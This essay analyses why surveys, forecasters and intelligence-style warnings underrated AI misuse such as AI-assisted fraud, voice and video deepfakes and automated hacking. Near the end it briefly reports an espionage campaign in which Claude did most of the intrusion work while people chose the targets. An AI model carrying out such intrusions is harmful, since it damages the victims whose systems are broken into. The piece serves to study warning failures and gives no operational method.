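Respondents who have not experienced a threat themselves can read about it, but much of the public information on hacking comes from companies that sell protection against it. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 public reports that such companies issued between 2009 and 2018, along with 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society groups such as charities, activists and journalists, and only 22 (4%) were mainly about those attacks.

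Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue that the reports are largely advertising. To win customers, companies write about attacks that involve a new technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. Journalists and small charities can't afford expensive protection, and attackers can often break into their systems with cheap, ordinary methods. For example, of the 57 company reports that covered APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, two focused on its attacks on civil society. Yet when Citizen Lab, a university research group, counted the targets of one APT28 campaign, civil society made up 21% of them, second only to governments at 24%.

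The study compares what companies publish with what independent researchers publish, and Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay accept that the independent reports lean towards civil society. They can't say how common each kind of attack is, and they did not survey practitioners, so the step from selective reports to skewed survey answers is an inference. As a precedent, they cite Russian interference in the 2016 US election, which worked partly through stolen emails and social media and surprised many scholars and officials. They suggest that company reports had led people to look for sabotage of infrastructure and large-scale spying.

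These companies would probably have missed the early misuse of generative AI in the same way. A swindler who uses a chatbot to write better letters to pensioners has an ordinary method, obscure victims and no reputation, whereas a state-backed spying campaign that runs largely on AI is newsworthy for its method, its victims and its perpetrator. If company reports shape what practitioners worry about, we should expect practitioners to react late to such fraud and strongly to such spying.

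Surveys of victims have a different weakness, which is that they may find too few victims to show a change reliably. If AI-assisted fraud hit one firm in 200 this year and one in 100 next year, a survey of 1,000 firms would find about five victims and then about ten, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. False answers make the results even less reliable. Florêncio and Herley point out that if a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% habitually lie, up to half of the reported cases may be invented.

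Figures on identity theft show how this affects a trend. The Federal Trade Commission's surveys put losses at $47 billion in 2004 and $54 billion in 2008, but at only $15.6 billion in the survey between them. Either the crime fell sharply and then rebounded, or the estimates were mostly noise. A real doubling of losses would be hard to see in such a series. But the errors that Florêncio and Herley describe push estimates upwards, because a victim can overstate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero. They explain why a survey might fail to detect a jump in AI fraud, but not why respondents would rate AI a minor threat.

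### Concern is not a forecast

Respondents could go beyond the list, but only to a limited extent. In 2022 and 2025 the Forum let them nominate any risk they thought was missing, and in 2025 they could also explain their choice of top risk in their own words. The 2022 list already mentioned AI in its definition of frontier technologies, so a careful reader would not have called it missing. A nominated risk also could not appear in the same year's ranking, which covered only the listed risks.

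These surveys may also never have promised early warning. The preface to the 2026 edition says that the report "does not offer predictions". A rank measures concern, and 30th place accurately records that respondents worried more about 29 other risks. Reading it as a forecast of AI misuse is a mistake that the Forum warned against. But the same preface says the report focuses leaders on "emerging challenges", and the ranking is poorly suited to that because a risk rises only when a large share of respondents has become worried about it.

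The surveys' rankings can change quickly when opinion does. Misinformation rose from 16th to first in a year, under the same scale, averaging and annual cycle that applied to AI. Misinformation had the advantage of its own entry, which the Forum had added in 2022, but AI also had one from autumn 2023 and stayed where it was. The design makes it easy to miss what a minority sees or what happens between editions, but it would not have stopped a majority from moving AI up the list in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

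Questionnaire design is an even weaker explanation for the low rank that ENISA's 2023 panel gave to AI-enhanced cyberattacks. The threat had its own entry, and the experts could read each other's comments and add their own. They largely agreed about its likelihood, so the average did not hide a large group of alarmed experts, and the threat ranked roughly where most of the panel thought it belonged.

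## Second explanation: experts underestimate the speed of AI progress

ENISA's 2023 panel may have ranked AI-enhanced cyberattacks low because its members expected AI to improve slowly. If so, a better questionnaire would have recorded their expectations more precisely without making them more accurate.

To test whether experts underestimate the speed of AI progress, we need forecasts with a date and a definite answer, which a ranking doesn't provide. Several groups have collected such forecasts about AI since 2021. Both AI specialists and skilled generalists usually underestimated progress, sometimes by several years.

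### Tetlock and the scoring of experts

Much of this work descends from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting checkable forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics for a living. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the average expert did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules such as assuming the recent trend would continue.

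Some people did forecast reliably better than others, and Tetlock's Good Judgment Project set out to find them. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. At the end of the season, the project ranked people by Brier score if they stated probabilities and by earnings if they traded on a prediction market. The superforecasters came from the top of these rankings (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

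The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and averaging it over many questions can hide a bad miss. Suppose forecasters are asked whether each of ten dramatic events will happen this year, and one of them does. A cautious forecaster who gave 2% to each scores 0.0004 on the nine non-events and 0.9604 on the tenth, an average of 0.096. A less cautious forecaster who gave 30% to each scores 0.09 nine times and 0.49 once, an average of 0.130. The cautious forecaster gets the better score despite having all but ruled out the one event that happened. The scoring is fair, since 30% was far too high for the other nine, but anyone choosing an adviser on a new technology would care a good deal about the tenth.

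Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann similarly complain that this line of research measures accuracy but does not fully account for time. Someone who sees a threat two years ahead is more useful than someone who sees it two weeks ahead, even if both end up assigning it the same probability.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the fullest test of this explanation from before ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025.

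Four of the 38 concerned AI's results on well-known tests. MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY a set of questions about long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The figures below come from *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

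| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone would be weak evidence of a mistake, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Four such surprises are stronger evidence. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of seeing all four, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because one general improvement in language models would raise all four results together. The forecasters therefore probably made one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

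The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they were still badly surprised. On the Olympiad question, the experts would score 0.84 under the simple Brier rule, where lower is better, and the superforecasters 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile. Yet individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

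The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median only cancels errors when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If five people guess 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 for a score that turns out to be 60, the median of 20 misses by 40 points.

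*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. Participants exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither group changed the other's views much. The short-run questions that have resolved don't settle who was right about those threats, because participants' accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

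### Misses before and after the tournament

The 2022 forecasters had a warning from an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest to predict AI test scores for the middle of 2022. Forecasters expected the best result on MATH to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes the contest in its discussion of unpredictability, which it treats as making every other AI risk worse, since safety measures lag when capabilities arrive early.

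That result came out in the summer of 2022, during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so participants could have considered it. Few seem to have given it enough weight, given the 9.3% and 21.4% in the table. According to Sarma and colleagues, machine-learning researchers improved in the second year of Steinhardt's contest, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

A later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment, a skill with an obvious connection to misuse. Most participants expected this after 2030. By April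 2025, a few months after they answered, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists.

AI researchers as a group did no better at predicting AI progress in mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

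### A panel that answers every month

Most of these projects surveyed people once or at long intervals. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same specialists for new forecasts each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields, and the organisers also survey superforecasters and the public. Because the same people return, researchers can tell whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because the sample changed.

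Several of the panel's forecasts have already proved wrong, some within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

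The 33% score is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and 33% means five correct answers. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the problems AI systems had solved. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%, probably on a different set of problems. Both scores are well above what the median expert expected for 2026.

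The panel did no better in spring 2026 on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that about five-sixths of the gain experts expected by December had arrived in under three weeks. Anthropic had revealed the model in April, so some panelists probably knew when they answered that a much stronger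 system existed.

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd, who sits on the panel and counts himself among its more bullish members, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027.

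Panelists have modestly raised their estimates of AI's importance. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the organisers asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. The most common view among superforecasters shifted from AI most likely being the technology of a decade to it most likely being the technology of a century.

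The question was about social impact fourteen years away, so a year of faster progress on tests didn't require anyone to change their forecast much. Still, the superforecasters changed theirs about twice as much as the experts did, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public.

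Superforecasters also expected AI to surpass them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, sooner than other groups did. Their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warns against reading this as confidence in AI. Many respondents thought the test favoured machines, since it relies on a human baseline from 2024 and many questions about weather, sport and financial data. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably drawn level with superforecasters. The 2028 forecast could still prove right, since it was for AI to surpass them. In a separate contest, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found ten professional forecasters ahead of the ten best AI systems by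 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points.

### Why the forecasts were slow

Good forecasters learn to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust it for the case at hand. This works well for coups and border clashes, which have a long record. Before 2022 no AI system had come near a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and a record of zero medals is very little help in predicting when the first will come. A forecaster who adjusts cautiously from zero will give a low probability, so the 2.3% forecast is about what one would expect.

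The way superforecasters earn the title probably strengthens this habit. They must score well on a hundred or so questions, many of them geopolitical, that resolve within months. The safest forecast on such questions is often that little will change, and forecasters learn quickly when they are wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, where feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A forecaster who underestimates how far AI will advance by 2030 may not find out until then. This can explain only part of the error, because most AI specialists never had that training and also underestimated the speed of progress.

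Some forecasters may not have known what the newest models could do. In the virology study, participants were wrong about the present as much as the future, because within months of the survey AI reached the level they expected in the 2030s. Only people who had tried the latest systems on hard laboratory problems could have known how close it was. De Neufville, who writes about forecasting, thought in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool for the job, but changed his mind after they began solving important open problems in mathematics. The tournament results also fit this explanation, since AI specialists did better than generalists on every test. But the evidence is indirect, and a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why people who followed the field closely, such as Todd, also expected progress to be slower than it was.

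Beliefs about spending and algorithmic progress may have mattered more. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the figures that Epoch, a research organisation, used to model AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending on AI development to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and experts by 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over three years, 11% annual growth multiplies spending by about 1.4, 34% by 2.4 and 91.4% by 7. Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same result from less computation, and superforecasters expected less of it too. Their range works out at a 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold gain each year, and Epoch's at 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold. Epoch's figures were also estimates, so they can't prove the forecasters wrong. But anyone who expected spending to grow by about 10% a year had good reason to expect test scores to rise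 slowly.

Todd blames two mistakes of his own. First, he treated equal gains in points as equal progress, but steady technical improvement tends to multiply low scores. By that measure, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. (The rule must fail near the top of a test, since a score of 60% can't double.) Second, he was unsure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This was sensible given the evidence he had, but his forecasts were too slow because the faster trend continued.

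### Testing the explanation

The same tournament participants overestimated progress in green technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain why they underestimated AI. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall further than it did, and their forecasts for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were much further off. These machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

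The comparison also weakens the case for relying on specialists. Specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI tests but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so the AI specialists' success may owe as much to a tendency to expect rapid change as to a better understanding of language models.

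Carelessness does not explain the underestimates any better. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Across the 12 domains, events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, although the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

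Some forecasts about AI were also too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the loudest public predictions, five of which had a verdict by 4 September 2026. Four had failed, including the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one that succeeded was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The tally doesn't represent forecasters in general, because a website that picks loud predictions will collect extreme ones. But three of the four failures concerned how far AI would take over people's work, and the success concerned a test. Todd finds a similar split, in that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

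Forecasters have revised their expectations in both directions, rather than lagging steadily behind AI progress. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks when well-known commentators expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. They moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 everyone who changed their date, except Todd, moved it later, and between January and April 2026 everyone who changed it moved it earlier again. They seem to have been reacting to excitement or disappointment over the latest product releases, rather than simply failing to learn, which would have left their dates unchanged.

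Surveys of researchers leave a similar doubt. Their median date for such AI moved from 2061, in a study published in 2018, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the researchers learned from events or fell back on an old habit of placing the breakthrough 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 date was 24 years away, which fits the habit, but the 2061 date was too distant to fit, so at least some of the shift probably reflects what the researchers had seen.

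### Would faster forecasts have changed the rankings?

If the World Economic Forum's respondents shared the forecasters' error about speed, they would expect AI to do serious harm eventually but not soon, and would rank it low over two years and high over ten. They have ranked it that way in every edition since AI got its own entry. Most of them are not AI specialists, and the panel's public respondents expected slower progress than its experts did, so the error may well be larger among the Forum's executives and officials. But respondents who judged the speed correctly and thought the harm would take years to follow would rank AI the same way, and the Forum did not ask for the forecasts that could distinguish the two groups.

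The biosecurity study shows how an error about capability can feed into a judgement about danger. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in April 2025, so by the experts' own reasoning the 0.3% was out of date within months. A written test doesn't show that an amateur could do the work at a laboratory bench, however. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the experts put the annual risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies blocked attempts to bypass their safeguards and DNA suppliers screened customers and orders.

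A fivefold rise is a strong reason to spend more on prevention. But it would barely show in a survey where people pick next year's most likely crisis, because the epidemic is still unlikely at 1.5%. Correcting the forecasts of AI progress would have changed the panel's probabilities much more than it would have changed the Forum's ranking of current crises.

The monthly panel has since forecast harm directly, in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and 25% by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign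 nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both.

Victims of cybercrime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. Experts also predicted the 2026 figure, expecting $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's 2026 figure will show which number was closer, but nobody will know for certain which forecast to score until 2030, when it is clear how fast AI progressed.

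## Third explanation: the warnings were given and not acted on

Perhaps the warnings were good enough, and the people who received them did too little. An accurate forecast has no effect unless someone receives it, believes it and acts on it. Several groups described AI-assisted fraud, fake media and automated hacking years before ChatGPT, and much of it later happened.

This explanation draws on research into surprise attacks by historians and political scientists since the 1960s. They define a warning failure as a failure to recognise a threat, pass on the warning, or act on it. They also distinguish strategic warning, notice that a kind of threat is emerging, from tactical warning, notice of a particular attack with its time, place or method. Almost all the early warnings about AI misuse were strategic.

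### Pearl Harbor and after

Roberta Wohlstetter showed in 1962 that American intelligence had collected many clues before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. She called the clues signals and the mass of irrelevant material around them noise. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, stress that she meant the signals were somewhere in the system, not that anyone had recognised them.

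The movements of the Japanese aircraft carriers show how hard that was. According to *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016), American listening stations last picked up radio signals from the carriers on 26 November. On 1 December naval intelligence still placed them in home waters, but they were crossing the Pacific in radio silence. The lack of radio signals was a warning sign, but ships in port might also have been silent.

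In a 1978 article, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that decision-makers make the crucial mistakes most often, analysts make them occasionally, and the people who collect information seldom do. Leaders are busy, have settled views, and know that a false alarm is expensive. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) gives the example of Israel in 1973. Its leaders received a warning before Egypt and Syria attacked, but hesitated to mobilise because it would hurt the economy and might provoke the war they feared.

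Betts also argued that such failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, and each remedy creates a new problem. If analysts warn more readily, for example, they raise more false alarms and leaders listen less.

*Anticipating Surprise*, a handbook by Cynthia Grabo, a career warning analyst in US intelligence, explains how analysts use indicators. In quiet times they list the steps an enemy would have to take before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel forward, and then watch for them. The best indicators are expensive steps that an enemy would be unlikely to take for any other reason. Writing the list early forces analysts to decide what would count as evidence before they have a stake in the answer.

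Most of this research examined failures, but Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compared them with successes. Dahl found that general warnings had preceded most of the failures, and that leaders acted when they had a precise warning and were willing to listen. Six months after Pearl Harbor, for example, American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway, a small Pacific atoll, and roughly when. Admiral Nimitz believed them and had his carriers waiting.

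Dahl's finding is a problem for anyone who wants to prepare early, because precise warnings take time to produce. Kern and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the longer analysts study the data, the surer they become and the less time leaders have left to act. A warning that fraudsters will telephone a particular bank next week would get attention, but the bank could not retrain its staff by then. A warning five years ahead would leave plenty of time, but would give nobody a reason to start right away.

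*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study for the US National Intelligence University, proposes replacing the terms "strategic" and "tactical" with four functions of warning. One of these, transition warning, fills the gap between strategic and tactical warning. Analysts follow a known threat closely and tell leaders when to put a prepared plan into effect. For AI misuse, that would have meant checking every few months how far criminals had got with the threats described in 2018.

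### Analysis, communication and reception

Ikani objects to calling a whole warning process a success or a failure, and instead scores it on three dimensions. Analysis covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. Communication, which Ikani calls process, covers whether the warning reached people who could act. Reception, or the political dimension, covers whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do. Each dimension is scored on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure. A warning can be a full success even if the event still happens, and Ikani counts the American warnings to President Biden about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example.

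Russian interference in the 2016 US election shows why it helps to score the dimensions separately. In 2014 Dutch intelligence broke into the network of Cozy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. The Dutch told the US National Security Agency in 2015, and the agency told the FBI that summer. In September an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body, which the group had hacked. The switchboard put him through to a general help desk. In a later call he reached an employee who doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a brief memo that alarmed nobody. The FBI then warned that one of the party's computers was sending data to Russia, but this stronger warning also failed to reach the party's leaders. The party began to cooperate fully in June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails in July.

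Ikani scores the analysis as a full success, the communication as a significant failure and the reception as moderate. The Obama administration believed the warnings, but it handled the hacking and the wider dispute with Russia separately and debated its options at length without choosing one. The score for analysis seems generous. The agencies knew who had broken in, but reading a rival's emails is ordinary espionage, and the surprise was that the Russians had them published.

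These scores are judgements, and another reader could move most of them a step up or down. They are still useful because each dimension has its own remedy. For example, better analysts would not have helped a party whose help desk took the warning call.

### When an unlikely threat justifies action

A leader who receives a warning has to decide whether the threat is likely enough to act on, and that threshold can be very low. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. Without the precaution, the average loss is *pL*, so the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

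If a precaution costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth taking when the probability of the threat is above 2%. If it would avert only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 2/50, or 4%. A leader can therefore agree that a threat will probably never materialise and still have good reason to act.

Blum and Paté-Cornell applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to Pearl Harbor. From documents of the time, they estimated that a US Navy analyst in late November 1941 should have given Manila Bay, in the Philippines, an 85.5% chance of being the carriers' next target and Oahu 9.5%. They set the loss from an attack on an unprepared Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert there at 0.00001, so in the simplest case an alert is justified when the chance of attack exceeds one in 100,000. Their model also updates the probabilities after every half-day of radio silence and allows for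 the two days the fleet would have needed to prepare. By this model, Oahu should have gone on alert on 2 December, when the estimated chance of an attack there within a week was close to zero. By 6 December it was still only 2.5%.

The result depends on how large the loss was compared with the cost of an alert. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders weighed the two, so they chose the figures themselves, knowing the outcome. If an alert had cost a thousand times as much, the simple threshold would have been 1%, and the 2 December estimate would have been below it. Even so, the example illustrates how the analysts could reasonably think Manila the more likely target and still have good reason to warn Oahu.

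The rule's drawback is that people who follow it will usually look foolish. If they act on threats that each have a 2% chance, nothing will happen about 49 times out of 50. Leaders may then stop listening, which Ikani calls cry-wolf syndrome. It contributed to Europe's surprise when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Poland's and Sweden's foreign ministers had repeatedly warned their colleagues, but other officials regarded them as hawks on Russia and discounted their warnings. We can count lost credibility as part of a precaution's cost. If it adds 3 to a cost of 2, the probability at which it is worth acting to avert a loss of 100 rises from 2% to 5%.

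A ranking gives a decision-maker no probability to compare with the threshold. A board can't tell from AI's 30th place in the World Economic Forum's survey whether the chance of serious harm is 0.2% or 20%, and the correct decision could differ between the two. The biosecurity experts' estimates for a human-caused epidemic, 0.3% or 1.5% depending on what AI could do, are far more useful. A safeguard that costs 1% of the loss it would avert is not worth buying at 0.3% but is at 1.5%.

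Even a perfect ranking by expected loss would be a poor guide to spending, because it leaves out the cost of precautions. Suppose threat A has an expected loss of 10 and would cost 20 to prevent, while threat B has an expected loss of 3 and would cost 1 to prevent. The money should go to B, even though A ranks first.

Ranking a threat highly doesn't guarantee good preparation for it. Britain's government had listed a major public health disaster among its gravest risks since 2010, but it was unready for COVID-19. Its planners had rated pandemic influenza 5 out of 5 for impact and new infectious diseases only 3, and had prepared mainly for influenza.

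### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included Jacob Steinhardt, who later ran the 2021 contest on AI test scores, and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. They considered only deliberate harm from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

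Their main argument was that AI could reduce the labour an attack requires. An attacker who researches one victim and writes a convincing personal email succeeds more often than one who sends the same crude message to a million people, but the research takes skill and time. If AI does that work cheaply, attackers no longer have to choose between quality and quantity. The authors expected more people to be able to carry out familiar attacks, against more victims, and noted that a fraudster might no longer need to speak the victim's language. They also expected new kinds of attack, including software that imitates a particular person's voice and, eventually, chatbots that might pass for someone else in a video chat.

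In Grabo's terms, the authors had already found several indicators. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tailored messages to Twitter users and got many of them to click on a link. Companies were starting to sell voice imitation. But the authors knew of no documented attack by a criminal using AI, and they said so openly.

Much of this came true, but mostly after the authors' five-year window ended in early 2023. In 2019 fraudsters took about €220,000 from a British energy firm, apparently by using software to imitate a chief executive's voice. The fake Biden calls and the Hong Kong video fraud came in 2024, and the first reports of AI doing most of the work in an intrusion came in 2025. Other scenarios have no known counterpart, such as one in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a German ministry and kills the finance minister. The authors said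 their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. On Ikani's scale the analysis looks like a near success, since the threats were mostly right and the timing somewhat early.

The communication was weaker. The report was public and written for a wide audience, but its four main recommendations were general. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers take the possible misuse of their work seriously, and that both borrow good practice from fields such as computer security and bring more kinds of people into the discussion. Under Proctor's principles, a warning must prompt distinct decisions, but these recommendations did not tell officials what to do or by when.

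AI developers reacted before governments did. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, because it feared malicious use, and it released the model in stages until November. The 2018 report had proposed that researchers assess risks before they publish, and three of its authors worked at OpenAI when it came out, so it may well have influenced the decision. Governments acted together only in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, when 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. ChatGPT probably did more to prompt it than the 2018 report did.

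### The 2019 workshop on future crime

In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London invited 31 people to spend two days ranking crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, seven came from companies, and ten came from public bodies such as the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

The delegates worked in six small groups. Each group wrote crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on four grids, one each for harm to victims, profit to criminals, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to stop. The grids had few squares at the ends and many in the middle, which made the groups pick out the extremes and spend less time on the rest. The organisers merged similar crimes, which left 18. They measured likelihood by adding achievability to difficulty of stopping, and impact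 by adding harm to profit. A crime's severity was the smaller of the two sums, so a crime had to be both likely and high in impact to rank high.

The delegates ranked fake audio and video first. They imagined criminals posing as someone's children in a video call to elderly parents, and callers using a fake voice to get into secure systems. They thought individuals would be easier targets than institutions, and the Hong Kong fraud against a company proved them partly wrong. They also placed terrorist attacks with driverless vehicles among the six gravest crimes, but these have not become a common threat. They put automated hacking that learns from experience in the middle group, partly because they were unsure that anyone could do it. The period they considered runs until 2034, so any score is provisional, but "near success" seems fair.

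The warning reached officials directly, since a third of the workshop's participants worked for public bodies. They received a relative ranking, with no probabilities or dates. Countermeasures were not a formal goal of the workshop, but the organisers later suggested comparing each crime's harm with how hard it would be to stop, and starting with crimes that are very harmful and fairly easy to stop. This comes close to the action threshold, because the difficulty of stopping a crime is a rough proxy for the cost of a precaution. We don't know of any measure by the police, ministers or banks that followed from the ranking, so we have not scored the reception.

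### The official assessments of 2024 and 2025

In its own assessment, published in January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises the public and companies on computer security, judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. In a second assessment, published in May 2025, the agency judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved.

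Six months later Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, so the second assessment was literally correct, but only narrowly. The first assessment is hard to check because nobody can say how much of the growth in cybercrime is due to AI, but both look like near successes.

These warnings were also more usable than the earlier ones. British intelligence assessments use a fixed scale for probability terms, on which "almost certain" means about 95% or more and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%. A 30% chance is far above most thresholds for action, but many readers would dismiss a risk described as "unlikely".

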